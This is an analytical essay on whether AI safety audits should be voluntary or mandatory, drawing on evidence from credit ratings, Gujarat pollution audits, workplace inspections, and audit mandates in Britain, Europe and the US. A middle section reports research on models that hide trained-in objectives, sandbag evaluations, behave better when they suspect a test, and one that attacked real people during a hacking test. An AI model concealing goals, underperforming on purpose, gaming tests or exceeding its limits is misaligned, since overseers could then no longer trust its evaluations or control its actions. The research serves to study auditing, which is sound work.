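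Bolton and colleagues consider three remedies. The first is to have the client pay before seeing the rating, so that the agency gains nothing by inflating it. The second is to also make the agency publish every rating it produces, because upfront payment alone doesn't end ratings shopping. The third is to oversee the agency's methods, because an agency that has already been paid may do careless work. They also find that requiring issuers to buy a rating from both agencies would be better than letting the agencies compete freely. An audit mandate resembles that requirement, but only if the developer can't pick the auditor or suppress the report.

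Their analysis suggests that AI auditors will be under unusual pressure, because rating agencies are more inclined to inflate ratings for large or regular clients, and an auditor of frontier developers has only a handful of possible clients. Field experiments on auditors' pay show how strong such pressure is.

### Why volunteers are a poor sample

When audits are voluntary, developers that expect to do well have more reason to agree to one. This selection effect distorts what a legislature can learn in two ways that may partly cancel out.

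Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of willing developers and 50% of unwilling ones have a serious fault in their safety controls. Willing developers cooperate, so their auditors find 80% of the faults. Unwilling developers do the minimum the law requires, and their auditors find 30%. A voluntary trial, which includes only willing developers, would find a fault in 8% of audits. Compulsory audits of unwilling developers would find a fault in 15% of cases and miss one in another 35%. A legislator relying on the trial could therefore underestimate how common serious faults are among unwilling developers and overestimate how many of them auditors would find.

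So a voluntary trial can make a mandate seem less necessary than it is and more effective than it would be. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, since a company recovering from a scandal may volunteer to restore trust and, by Harbaugh and To's argument, mediocre companies may be especially eager to volunteer. Studies of other industries show which pattern is common there, but frontier AI has too few developers for a reliable statistical correction for selection.

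Broad participation would only partly solve the problem, because even if every leading developer volunteered, as the six signatories of the White House accord have promised to do, each could still choose which models to submit and how much to show. Selecting companies at random would make the sample representative only if they could not refuse, which would mean the trial was no longer voluntary.

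### A ten-year calculation

A poor sample might still be worth waiting for. As an illustration, suppose a legislature looks ten years ahead and counts each year equally. An audit mandate is worth 100 a year to the public if it is well designed and −40 if it is badly designed. The legislature thinks the two are equally likely, so the mandate's expected value is 30 a year.

| What the legislature does | Calculation | Expected value |
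|---|---|---|
| Imposes a mandate now that it can never repeal | 10 × 30 | 300 |
| Holds a two-year voluntary trial that reveals the truth, then imposes the mandate only if the design is good | 8 × ½ × 100 | 400 |
| Imposes a mandate now, learns within two years whether the design is good, and repeals it if not | (2 × 30) + (8 × ½ × 100) | 460 |

The trial is worth 60 less than the irrevocable mandate over the first two years. But it avoids an even chance of eight bad years, which adds 160, so it is worth 100 more overall.

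That assumes a perfect trial. Suppose instead that its verdict is right with probability *q*. If the design is good, the legislature adopts it with probability *q* and gains 800 over eight years. If the design is bad, the legislature adopts it by mistake with probability 1 − *q* and loses 320. The expected value is:

½ × 800*q* − ½ × 320(1 − *q*) = 560*q* − 160

The trial is worth more than the 300 from an immediate, irrevocable mandate only when *q*, the probability that the trial gives the right answer, is above 460/560, or about 0.82. A trial that is right four times in five is worth 288, so the legislature would do slightly better with the immediate mandate. Selection effects lower *q* because a trial among willing companies may give the wrong answer about unwilling ones.

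The repealable mandate does best because it provides some benefit while the legislature learns and also tests the design on unwilling companies. The choice therefore depends on how much the legislature would learn from each option and how easily it could repeal a mandate. Anthropic used both considerations in 2024 to argue for practice runs, saying that regulations are hard to remove and that voluntary testing would show which ones work.

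A legislature may fail to repeal a bad mandate. If it would repeal one with probability *r*, acting now is worth 300 + 160*r*, which exceeds the 400 from a perfect trial when *r* is above 0.625. The legislature may also fail to pass a mandate after a successful trial. If it passed one only three times in four, the trial's value would fall from 400 to 300. A phased mandate is less vulnerable to such inaction because it takes effect unless somebody stops it. If the legislature passed one with a two-year delay, used the delay for a perfect trial and repealed a bad design three times in four, the value would be 360.

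The ranking also depends on the initial chance that the design is good. If that chance were below about 29%, the mandate would do harm on average during its first two years, and a perfect trial would be better than even a mandate that the legislature was certain to repeal if it turned out badly.

### Formal models that reach other answers

Economists who model AI regulation disagree about waiting largely because they assume different things about how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's dangers over time. They conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, and that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly if the damage grows with the technology's power.

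Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms show up only through real use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equally important periods and, if harmful, also does damage of 2 in each. Without learning, society should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below one half. If use reveals whether AI is harmful and society can then stop, the limit rises to two thirds. If society cannot stop, full adoption at once makes sense only below one third. Gans is writing about adopting AI, but the same reasoning applies to adopting a mandate. If only a real mandate reveals how unwilling companies behave, that is a reason to pass one early, provided the legislature can repeal it.

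The ten-year calculation also treats every year alike, but the danger from AI may grow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that wants to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development. Delay is valuable only if safety researchers use the time productively, and nobody has measured how much risk their work removes. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, devoting all computing power to safety research before resuming development cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. But this requires safety research to be at least moderately productive, and the regulator has to write the rules before knowing whether it is. A legislature that delays an audit mandate without slowing development does not give researchers this extra time, because the models keep improving during the trial.

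*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) favours a compromise between permission and prohibition, in which the regulator caps how fast a company may scale up a technology and adjusts the cap as information arrives. This policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows. A company that goes slower than the cap does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and the public also benefits from that caution. Of the policies with the same worst-case guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Audits could supply some of the information for adjusting the cap, but the regulator would need a reliable measure of scale to enforce it.

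Other models suggest that the choice of regulator or legal instrument matters as much as timing. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares direct government regulation with a market of private regulators that the government oversees. Under uncertainty, the private regulators better balance reducing risk against avoiding overregulation, but the government must still be well equipped to monitor them. Gans separately finds that rules that apply after harm occurs, especially liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. That finding is less reassuring for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible.

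Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, make the clearest case for compulsory testing. They assume that the developer is more optimistic about its product than the rest of society, and so may release something that society would rather test first. A tax on expected harm does not fix this, because the regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is. Under the best policy, the regulator either permits release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then decides after the trial whether to allow general release. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a voluntary trial. The policy depends on being able to withdraw the product, which is impossible once a developer has published a model's weights. It also depends on how the problem is modelled. In an earlier paper of the same title, Teles, Guerreiro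 and Rebelo (2023) found that compulsory testing was not enough by itself, but that combining it with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap.

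## Controlled experiments on auditors' pay, independence and access

According to the theory of ratings shopping, auditors are lenient with clients who choose and pay them. Four economists tested this on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose and paid the auditors at a random half of the factories, then checked the auditors' figures. The law already required every factory in the study to be audited, so the experiment compares two ways of running mandatory audits. It cannot show how mandatory audits compare with voluntary ones.

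### Who pays the auditor: factories in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each factory hires a private auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator. A factory that submits no audit can lose its water and electricity. To guard against lax auditing, the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor that files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

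The safeguards did not work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The study covered 473 factories. For 233 of them, the researchers changed four things:

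- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

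The other 240 factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of these factories too, so the researchers could compare reported and actual levels under both systems.

At factories that had hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of chimneys exceeded the legal limit for particles. The colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention:

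| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Colleges' re-measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Researchers assigned the auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, but some false reporting continued, as the gap in the table's second row suggests.

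In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories they had been assigned than at factories that had hired them. The leniency therefore came mostly from how the market was organized rather than from a few bad firms. Gujarat's auditors were all certified, so this finding matters for schemes like California's, which designates competent auditors but lets developers choose among them.

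Honest reports also changed what the factories did. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with assigned auditors. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. Those were the ones with most to fear from an accurate report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power, compared with under 10% when pollution was only slightly over. An AI audit may similarly change little if the regulator seldom acts on what it finds. (The size of the average reduction is uncertain. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons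 to think those readings were genuine.)

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-measurement, for example, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory. Two years may also be too short to show whether the new system would last, since the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

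Making audits mandatory did not produce full participation either. Under both systems, roughly 30% of the factories submitted no audit in any one year, some risking a penalty. Duflo and colleagues find signs that the dirtiest factories were especially likely to skip the audit when they could choose their own auditor. A loosely enforced mandate can therefore also have a selection effect.

Anthropic's 2026 proposal, in which agencies would assign evaluators at random and pay them from a common fund, closely resembles the Gujarat system. But re-measurement would be harder to copy. A second team can rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, much as it could take another water sample, but it cannot re-measure a judgement that a company's safety plan is adequate. Because there are so few developers, officials would also have to re-check a much larger share of audits. If they re-check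 one audit in five, they have an 89% chance of re-checking at least one false audit when an auditor falsifies ten, but only a 49% chance when the auditor falsifies three. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments should probably last longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. Auditors of frontier developers seem likely to need that time.

### Public inspectors and workplace injuries

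In Gujarat, all the factories were subject to audit and only the auditors' incentives varied. A study in California, of government safety inspectors rather than private auditors, varied whether an inspector came at all.

It is usually hard to tell whether inspections work, because inspected workplaces differ from uninspected ones. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that standard comparisons of the two groups can be highly inaccurate, even after statistical adjustment. California's safety agency, however, chose some workplaces for inspection at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower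 workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages or the companies' survival.

Because the agency drew the sample at random, the result covers workplaces that would never have volunteered. It is also evidence that compulsory checks of this kind need not hurt business. But it measures the effect of one visit, not of the law. Both groups had to obey the same safety rules and knew that an inspector might come, so the estimate leaves out any injuries that this threat prevented.

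Injuries are common enough to count, but AI audits are partly meant to prevent catastrophes that have never happened. A trial could not count how many catastrophes the audits prevented, so researchers would have to count something else, such as the serious faults that auditors found and developers then fixed.

### What an auditor can find in a model

Even an honest, well-paid auditor may miss a fault in a model if the developer gives the auditor too little access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model requests and read its answers. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations, so the auditor can run stronger attacks and retrain the model to see what it can do. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code,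 internal documents and the developer's own test results.

Audits at that time relied mainly on black-box access. The paper argued that auditors with only this access could not examine a model rigorously, and that every audit report should state what access the auditors had. It drew on technical research about what each kind of access allows and did not compare the work of auditors who had different kinds.

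Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made such a comparison the following year, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a secret goal and asked teams who did not know the goal to find it. They prepared the model in three steps:

1. They trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate.
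2. They trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It then began to exploit others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general goal of pleasing reward models, whatever the user wanted.
3. They trained it not to admit this when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the goal, using manipulative prompts, searches of the training data and tools that examine the model's internal workings. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

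This fits the argument for deeper access, but only one team worked without it, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit. If a model developed a bad goal by accident, its training data might not contain such a clue.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a harder version, testing ten ways to detect "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Methods that used only the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Methods that examined the models' internal activity were more promising, but the first team found ways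 to defeat them. Retraining a sandbagging model on even one correct demonstration restored its full ability. However, retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so a better score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. That may not matter to an auditor who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be, because retraining reveals the ability in either case, but the developer has to let the auditor retrain the model.

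In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They gave it 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and varied its tools. Tools for examining a model's internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that need only black-box access and generate a wide variety of questions for the model. Some tools that had worked well by themselves did not help the agent. So the 2024 argument needs a qualification: deeper access makes more methods possible, but it helps an auditor only if those methods work and the auditor can use them well.

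In all these studies, the researchers planted the faults and the auditors knew there might be something to find. A security incident in July 2026 provides evidence about a fault that nobody planted. During a test of its hacking skills at AISI, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Anthropic had audited the model before release with all the access a developer has, but writes that this auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". An outside auditor with the same access and methods would probably have missed it too.

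### When the model suspects a test

Auditors of factories and workplaces also have to worry that people behave better when they know someone is checking. In Gujarat, auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters on the day of the visit. An AI model may be able to work out from the test itself that it is being checked.

In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents such results as part of a wider decline in how easily people can oversee AI systems. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that Anthropic and two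 outside evaluators had found Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, much better than its predecessors at recognizing tests. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

A model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it is not, or may decide that it is and behave as it would have anyway. The 96% therefore doesn't measure how often the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, which is what matters for an audit. There is less evidence on that, and it is more mixed.

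Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its own automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic barely estimated how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

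Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gives one such estimate. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time on a task that tempts models to cheat, but 7% of the time when the author added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The author spent a couple of days on the work, calls it very tentative, and tried only one task in this way.

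In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by contrast, all six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and giving it a wrong purpose made them worse. Some models had apparently inferred the wrong purpose on their own. Tests can therefore overstate how dangerous a model is, as well as understate it.

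If models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, a pass is weaker evidence that a model is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five has a serious hidden fault, and that a test exposes 80% of faulty models and passes every sound one. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is faulty from 20% to about 5%. But if nine in ten of the faulty models that would have failed recognize the test and behave well, the test exposes only 8% of faulty models, and a pass lowers the chance of a fault only to about 19%. A failure would still prove that the model was faulty.

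A failure can also be ambiguous, because a developer can say that the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real. AISI's researchers investigated this after the July incident by repeating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

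An auditor needs access to tell whether a model passed a test only because it suspected it was being tested. An auditor who sees only the model's answers can't count how often it had that suspicion, let alone show that the suspicion affected a choice, as Anthropic did using the model's internals. An auditor can also compare test results with records of how the model behaves in real use, as OpenAI did, but only the developer can supply those records.

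### The experiment that nobody has run

None of these studies randomly assigned developers to voluntary or mandatory audits, although that comparison would be most useful to a legislature choosing between them. The Gujarat factories were all required to have audits, the California workplaces were all subject to inspection, and the AI auditors worked on models that researchers had provided voluntarily.

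Such an experiment would be difficult because there are so few frontier developers that even a large difference between groups could be due to chance. For example, a government could choose five of ten developers at random and require them to be audited, leaving the other five free to refuse. Two years later, four of the five companies that were free to refuse might have had a serious safety failure, compared with one of the five that were required to have audits. If the requirement made no difference and five of the ten companies were going to fail anyway, chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to the mandate about one time in ten.

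The two groups would also affect each other. Tentative evidence from Gujarat suggests that auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked became more accurate at the ordinary factories too. AI companies would share auditors in the same way, and companies not required to have audits might behave better because they expected to be required to soon. Both effects would make a mandate look less effective than it was.

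A government could still run smaller experiments once audits were mandatory. Each developer releases several models a year, so a regulator could decide at random, for each release, whether the auditor receives the training data or whether a second auditor repeats the tests. After a few dozen releases, the regulator would have some idea of whether each measure helps auditors find more faults. It would still not know what the same companies would have shown an auditor if they had been free to refuse.

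## Natural experiments with voluntary and compulsory audits in other industries

Evidence from other industries comes closer to answering that question, because governments have sometimes switched companies from compulsory audits to voluntary ones, or the other way round. When a rule changes for some companies and not others, for reasons that have little to do with the companies themselves, researchers can study the change almost as if they had arranged it. Economists call this a natural experiment. Suppose a law requires an audit from every company with annual sales above £1 million. A company with sales of £1.05 million is much like one with £0.95 million, but only the larger one must have an audit. If the two groups then differ sharply, the law is probably the cause.

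Nobody assigns these companies at random, so these comparisons have more room for error than the Gujarat experiment. Companies may hold down their reported sales to stay under the threshold, and other things may change in the same year as the law. The result also applies best to companies close to the threshold, which are usually small.

A simple comparison of companies that volunteer for audits with those that don't is weaker evidence still. *Voluntary Audits and the Cost of Debt Capital for Privately Held Firms* (Kim, Simunic and colleagues, 2011) found that private Korean companies that chose an audit borrowed more cheaply than those that didn't. Lenders may have trusted the audited accounts more, but the companies that chose audits may also have been safer borrowers to begin with. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in their data, but not for a manager's private confidence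 in the books.

### Britain lets small companies drop their audits

A change in British law helps separate the two explanations. Until 1994, Britain required even the smallest private companies to have their accounts audited. It exempted them that year and later raised the size limit several times. In 2004 the limit on annual sales rose from £1 million to £5.6 million, so many companies could choose for the first time whether to have an audit.

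Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, focused on companies that were audited both before and after they became exempt from mandatory audits. Lenders had no more assurance about these companies' accounts than before, because an auditor checked them in both periods, but they now knew that the company wanted the audit. These companies' credit ratings went up. Companies that dropped their audits had their ratings cut, partly because dropping an audit looked bad and partly because nobody was checking the accounts any more.

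A mandate therefore prevents lenders from using a company's choice to be audited as a sign of its risk. Suppose half of all borrowers have a 2% chance of defaulting and half have a 6% chance, and audits alone do not reveal which is which. If every company must have an audit, a lender has to charge them all for the average risk of 4%. If audits are optional and only the safer companies keep them, the lender can charge those companies for a 2% risk and the rest for 6%. The average risk is still 4%, because making audits optional helps the lender tell the companies apart but does not make any of them safer.

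Showing which companies choose to be audited can still have useful effects. Kausar, Shroff and White (2016) also used the British exemption in *Real effects of the audit choice*. Companies borrowed more, invested more and performed better once lenders and investors could see that they had chosen their audits. The effects were larger for companies that had been short of finance and smaller for those with other ways of reassuring lenders. So the old mandate seems to have harmed sound companies that had no good way to show they were sound.

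A company that was already planning to expand might have kept its audit to please the bank, in which case some of the growth would have happened anyway. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the effect was larger among companies short of finance. A more serious limitation for AI is that Britain was ending a decades-old mandate. It had plenty of trained auditors, settled accounting rules and lenders who knew how to read an audit report, all of which a country starting with voluntary audits in a new field lacks.

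A company's choice to be audited is also informative only if some companies decline. All six signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire auditors under political pressure, so outsiders can no longer learn much about any one of them from its agreement. These commitments may therefore have neither the informational advantage of voluntary audits nor the legal force of compulsory ones.

### Europe's mandates create more auditors and cheaper audits

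The British studies measured what lenders learned from a company's choice of whether to be audited. A mandate also changes the market for auditors, and this effect can be measured in Europe. Since the 1980s, European Union law has required limited-liability companies to have their accounts audited, but member states may exempt private companies below two of three limits on assets, sales and employees. The limits differ between countries and have changed over time. Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023), in *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors*, used these differences to compare markets where the law covered more or fewer companies.

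They first checked that the mandate led more companies to have audits. Among German companies, being above the limits raised the likelihood of having an audit by 63 percentage points. Larger companies were more likely to want an audit regardless of the law, but many companies just above the limits would evidently not have bought one voluntarily.

Across the EU, Breuer and colleagues estimated what happened when the share of companies under a mandate rose by 10 percentage points:

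| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of audit firms in the country | +7% |
| Concentration of the audit market | −9% |
| Number of clients of a given audit firm | +2.5% |
| Average size of that firm's clients | −5.8% |
| Number of people it employs | +3% |

Audit mandates in Europe brought new audit firms into the market, which bears on the complaint that there are too few AI auditors to support a mandate. But in the German data, the average auditor's wage fell as the number of auditors grew, which is odd because employers who need more workers usually have to pay more. Breuer and colleagues attribute the fall to companies that see no value in an audit and look for the cheapest one that satisfies the law. Small new firms with less experienced staff supply these audits. If ten auditors earn €60,000 each and a mandate attracts ten more who earn €40,000 each, the average falls to €50,000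 without anyone taking a pay cut.

The choice of auditor supports the same conclusion. The four largest accounting firms charge more and have a reputation for better work. Among German companies that had an audit, those just above the limits were much less likely to use one of the four than those just below, which had volunteered. The audit industry benefited most clearly, while Breuer and colleagues found no significant benefits to companies or the people who deal with them, such as higher productivity or better tax collection.

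However, wages and audit firm size are indirect measures of quality, and a small company with simple accounts may not need an expensive auditor. A cheap audit of a company that would otherwise have had none might still catch or deter some fraud, and that benefit would be hard to see in productivity figures. The European companies also chose their own auditors, as the ordinary factories in Gujarat did. The European evidence is therefore a strong warning about mandates that let companies choose their auditors, but it is less informative about mandates that don't.

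### American companies before and after 1934

European mandates mostly concern small private companies. Frontier developers, with their large outside investors, look more like companies traded on American stock exchanges, for which the United States introduced compulsory audits in the 1930s. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, searched the archived annual reports of 1,528 such companies for auditors' statements. The share of public companies with an audit rose from fewer than 30% in 1900 to about 80% by 1933, although federal law did not yet require audits for most of them.

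Public companies had private reasons to hire auditors. Their managers spend investors' money, and investors are more willing to provide it if an outsider has checked the accounts. The New York Stock Exchange added some pressure in April 1932, when it began asking companies that sought a listing to commit to annual audits. Companies also seem to have chosen their auditors with some care, favouring those who specialized in their industry and had many other clients, and so depended less on any one client.

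Congress passed two laws after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies to include audited accounts in the prospectus when they sold new securities on an exchange, and let investors sue a negligent auditor. Before then, generally only the client could sue for ordinary negligence. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Within months, the SEC required exchange-traded companies to have their annual reports audited.

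The share of companies with an audit was about 16 percentage points higher after 1934 than before, but it had been rising for decades. After Bourveau and colleagues accounted for that trend, the increase was between 4 and 6 points. They also compared the companies under the mandate with two groups outside it, transport companies and companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges, and found differences too small to distinguish from chance. Compared with companies that already had audits, the mandate had no significant effect on the market value of the companies it forced to have them, or on how easily investors could trade their shares.

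The law's content also mostly followed what companies and auditors were already doing. Its drafters considered using federal auditors, or at least federal licences for private ones, but leading auditors persuaded them that this would be costly and unnecessary. The SEC had the power to set auditing standards but at first left them to the profession, which had been working with the stock exchange since the 1920s to harmonize its methods. In the version of their study published in 2025, Bourveau and colleagues describe the role of early regulation as "seemingly limited to codifying existing practices".

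This history supports the case for learning first, since a voluntary system grew to cover most of the market and the law then built on it. But that took more than thirty years. *What the ESG field can learn*, an article from ESSEC Knowledge, uses the same history to advise patience in another young field, the checking of companies' environmental and social claims. Legislators worried about AI may not have that long. Audits also seem to have spread faster after corporate scandals, which suggests that some companies hired auditors because they had seen others fail. Waiting for failures to encourage audits is too dangerous in an industry where those failures could be catastrophic.

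The average effect may also understate what a mandate achieves. Some of the companies it forced to have audits were large, and those that never had one, either because they were exempt or because they didn't comply, were on average larger and more profitable than the rest. If one frontier developer in five refuses an audit and that developer has the dangerous model, the public cannot avoid the consequences the way investors can avoid the 20% of companies without audits.

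### What auditors promised and what they failed to check

In the same period, auditors' statements became about 50% longer, and auditors moved from vouching for a company's financial position to giving a narrower opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted principles. The change gathered pace in 1932, before either law, because a court increased auditors' liability by holding in *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* that outsiders could sue them for gross negligence. An AI auditor facing similar liability might prefer to report that a developer followed its own safety framework rather than that its model is safe, and a reader could easily mistake one for the other.

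The weakness of the inherited practice became clear in 1938, when investors learned that McKesson & Robbins, a listed drug company, had invented about $19 million of the $87 million in assets on its books. Its president, a convicted swindler living under a false name, had produced paperwork for a drug trade that did not exist. Price Waterhouse, the largest auditor in Bourveau and colleagues' data, had approved the accounts year after year. Its staff examined the documents but did not go to the warehouses to see the stock or write to the supposed customers to confirm their debts, because customary practice required neither.

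The profession made both checks standard the following year. The SEC had not taken much interest in how auditors worked until this case. Decades of voluntary audits had not exposed the gap, and it remained after four years of compulsory audits. Running audits for a period will reveal this kind of weakness only if somebody tests them against facts that the auditor does not control, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat and as researchers do when they plant a fault in a model.

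Even then, American auditors largely regulated themselves until 2002, when Congress responded to Enron and other scandals by creating a body to oversee them. Williams (2021), in *The Alchemy of Effective Auditor Regulation*, writes that the profession has failed repeatedly and lists many institutions that have tried to fix it. A legislature that passes an audit mandate should expect to revise it.

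### A voluntary safety programme in the chemical industry

False financial accounts mostly hurt investors, who can demand an audit before they invest. People who live near a chemical plant have less power to demand one, and so do people whom an AI model might harm. The chemical industry ran a large voluntary safety programme that began without outside audits and later added them.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt it, but membership was voluntary. Its six codes contained more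 than 100 management practices, in areas such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. The codes specified which processes companies had to have but let them set their own targets. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress and did not need outside verification, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

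King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies, using the figures American plants report to the government. Companies that joined were larger and better known, and polluted more than others in the same line of business. The selection effect ran the other way in the British audit studies, where the sounder companies volunteered. A well-known company with a poor record has a lot to gain from a respectable label, especially if the label costs little and makes good and bad companies look alike.

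Members of Responsible Care did not clean up faster than non-members. In some estimates they improved more slowly, but that difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so King and Lenox are cautious about saying that the programme did harm. The whole industry was improving at the time, and its total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Someone who looked only at members would have seen a large improvement after 1989 and might have credited the programme.

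The results for accidents are better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that members' plants had fewer accidents. One plausible reason for the contrast is that an explosion harms the whole industry's reputation, which gives members a shared interest in preventing one, while few outsiders notice a slow leak. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the programme also protected the industry's reputation, as an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the programme began. If a voluntary audit scheme for AI followed this pattern, developers would work hardest on failures that make headlines, and the scheme would reassure the public whether or not it reduced the less visible risks.

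King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation programme, which by one well-known account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The nuclear programme had fewer companies, which faced less competition, and it was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The industry body twice gave the commission its own critical assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered the plant to shut down. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs informed outsiders who can impose penalties.

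### What outside certification added

The chemical industry's association later followed part of that advice. From 2005 it required members to have independent, accredited auditors examine their headquarters and plants. Members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and get a new certificate every three years. Because non-members had no such duty, researchers could compare how the two groups changed.

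Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, but they would probably have detected a large one.

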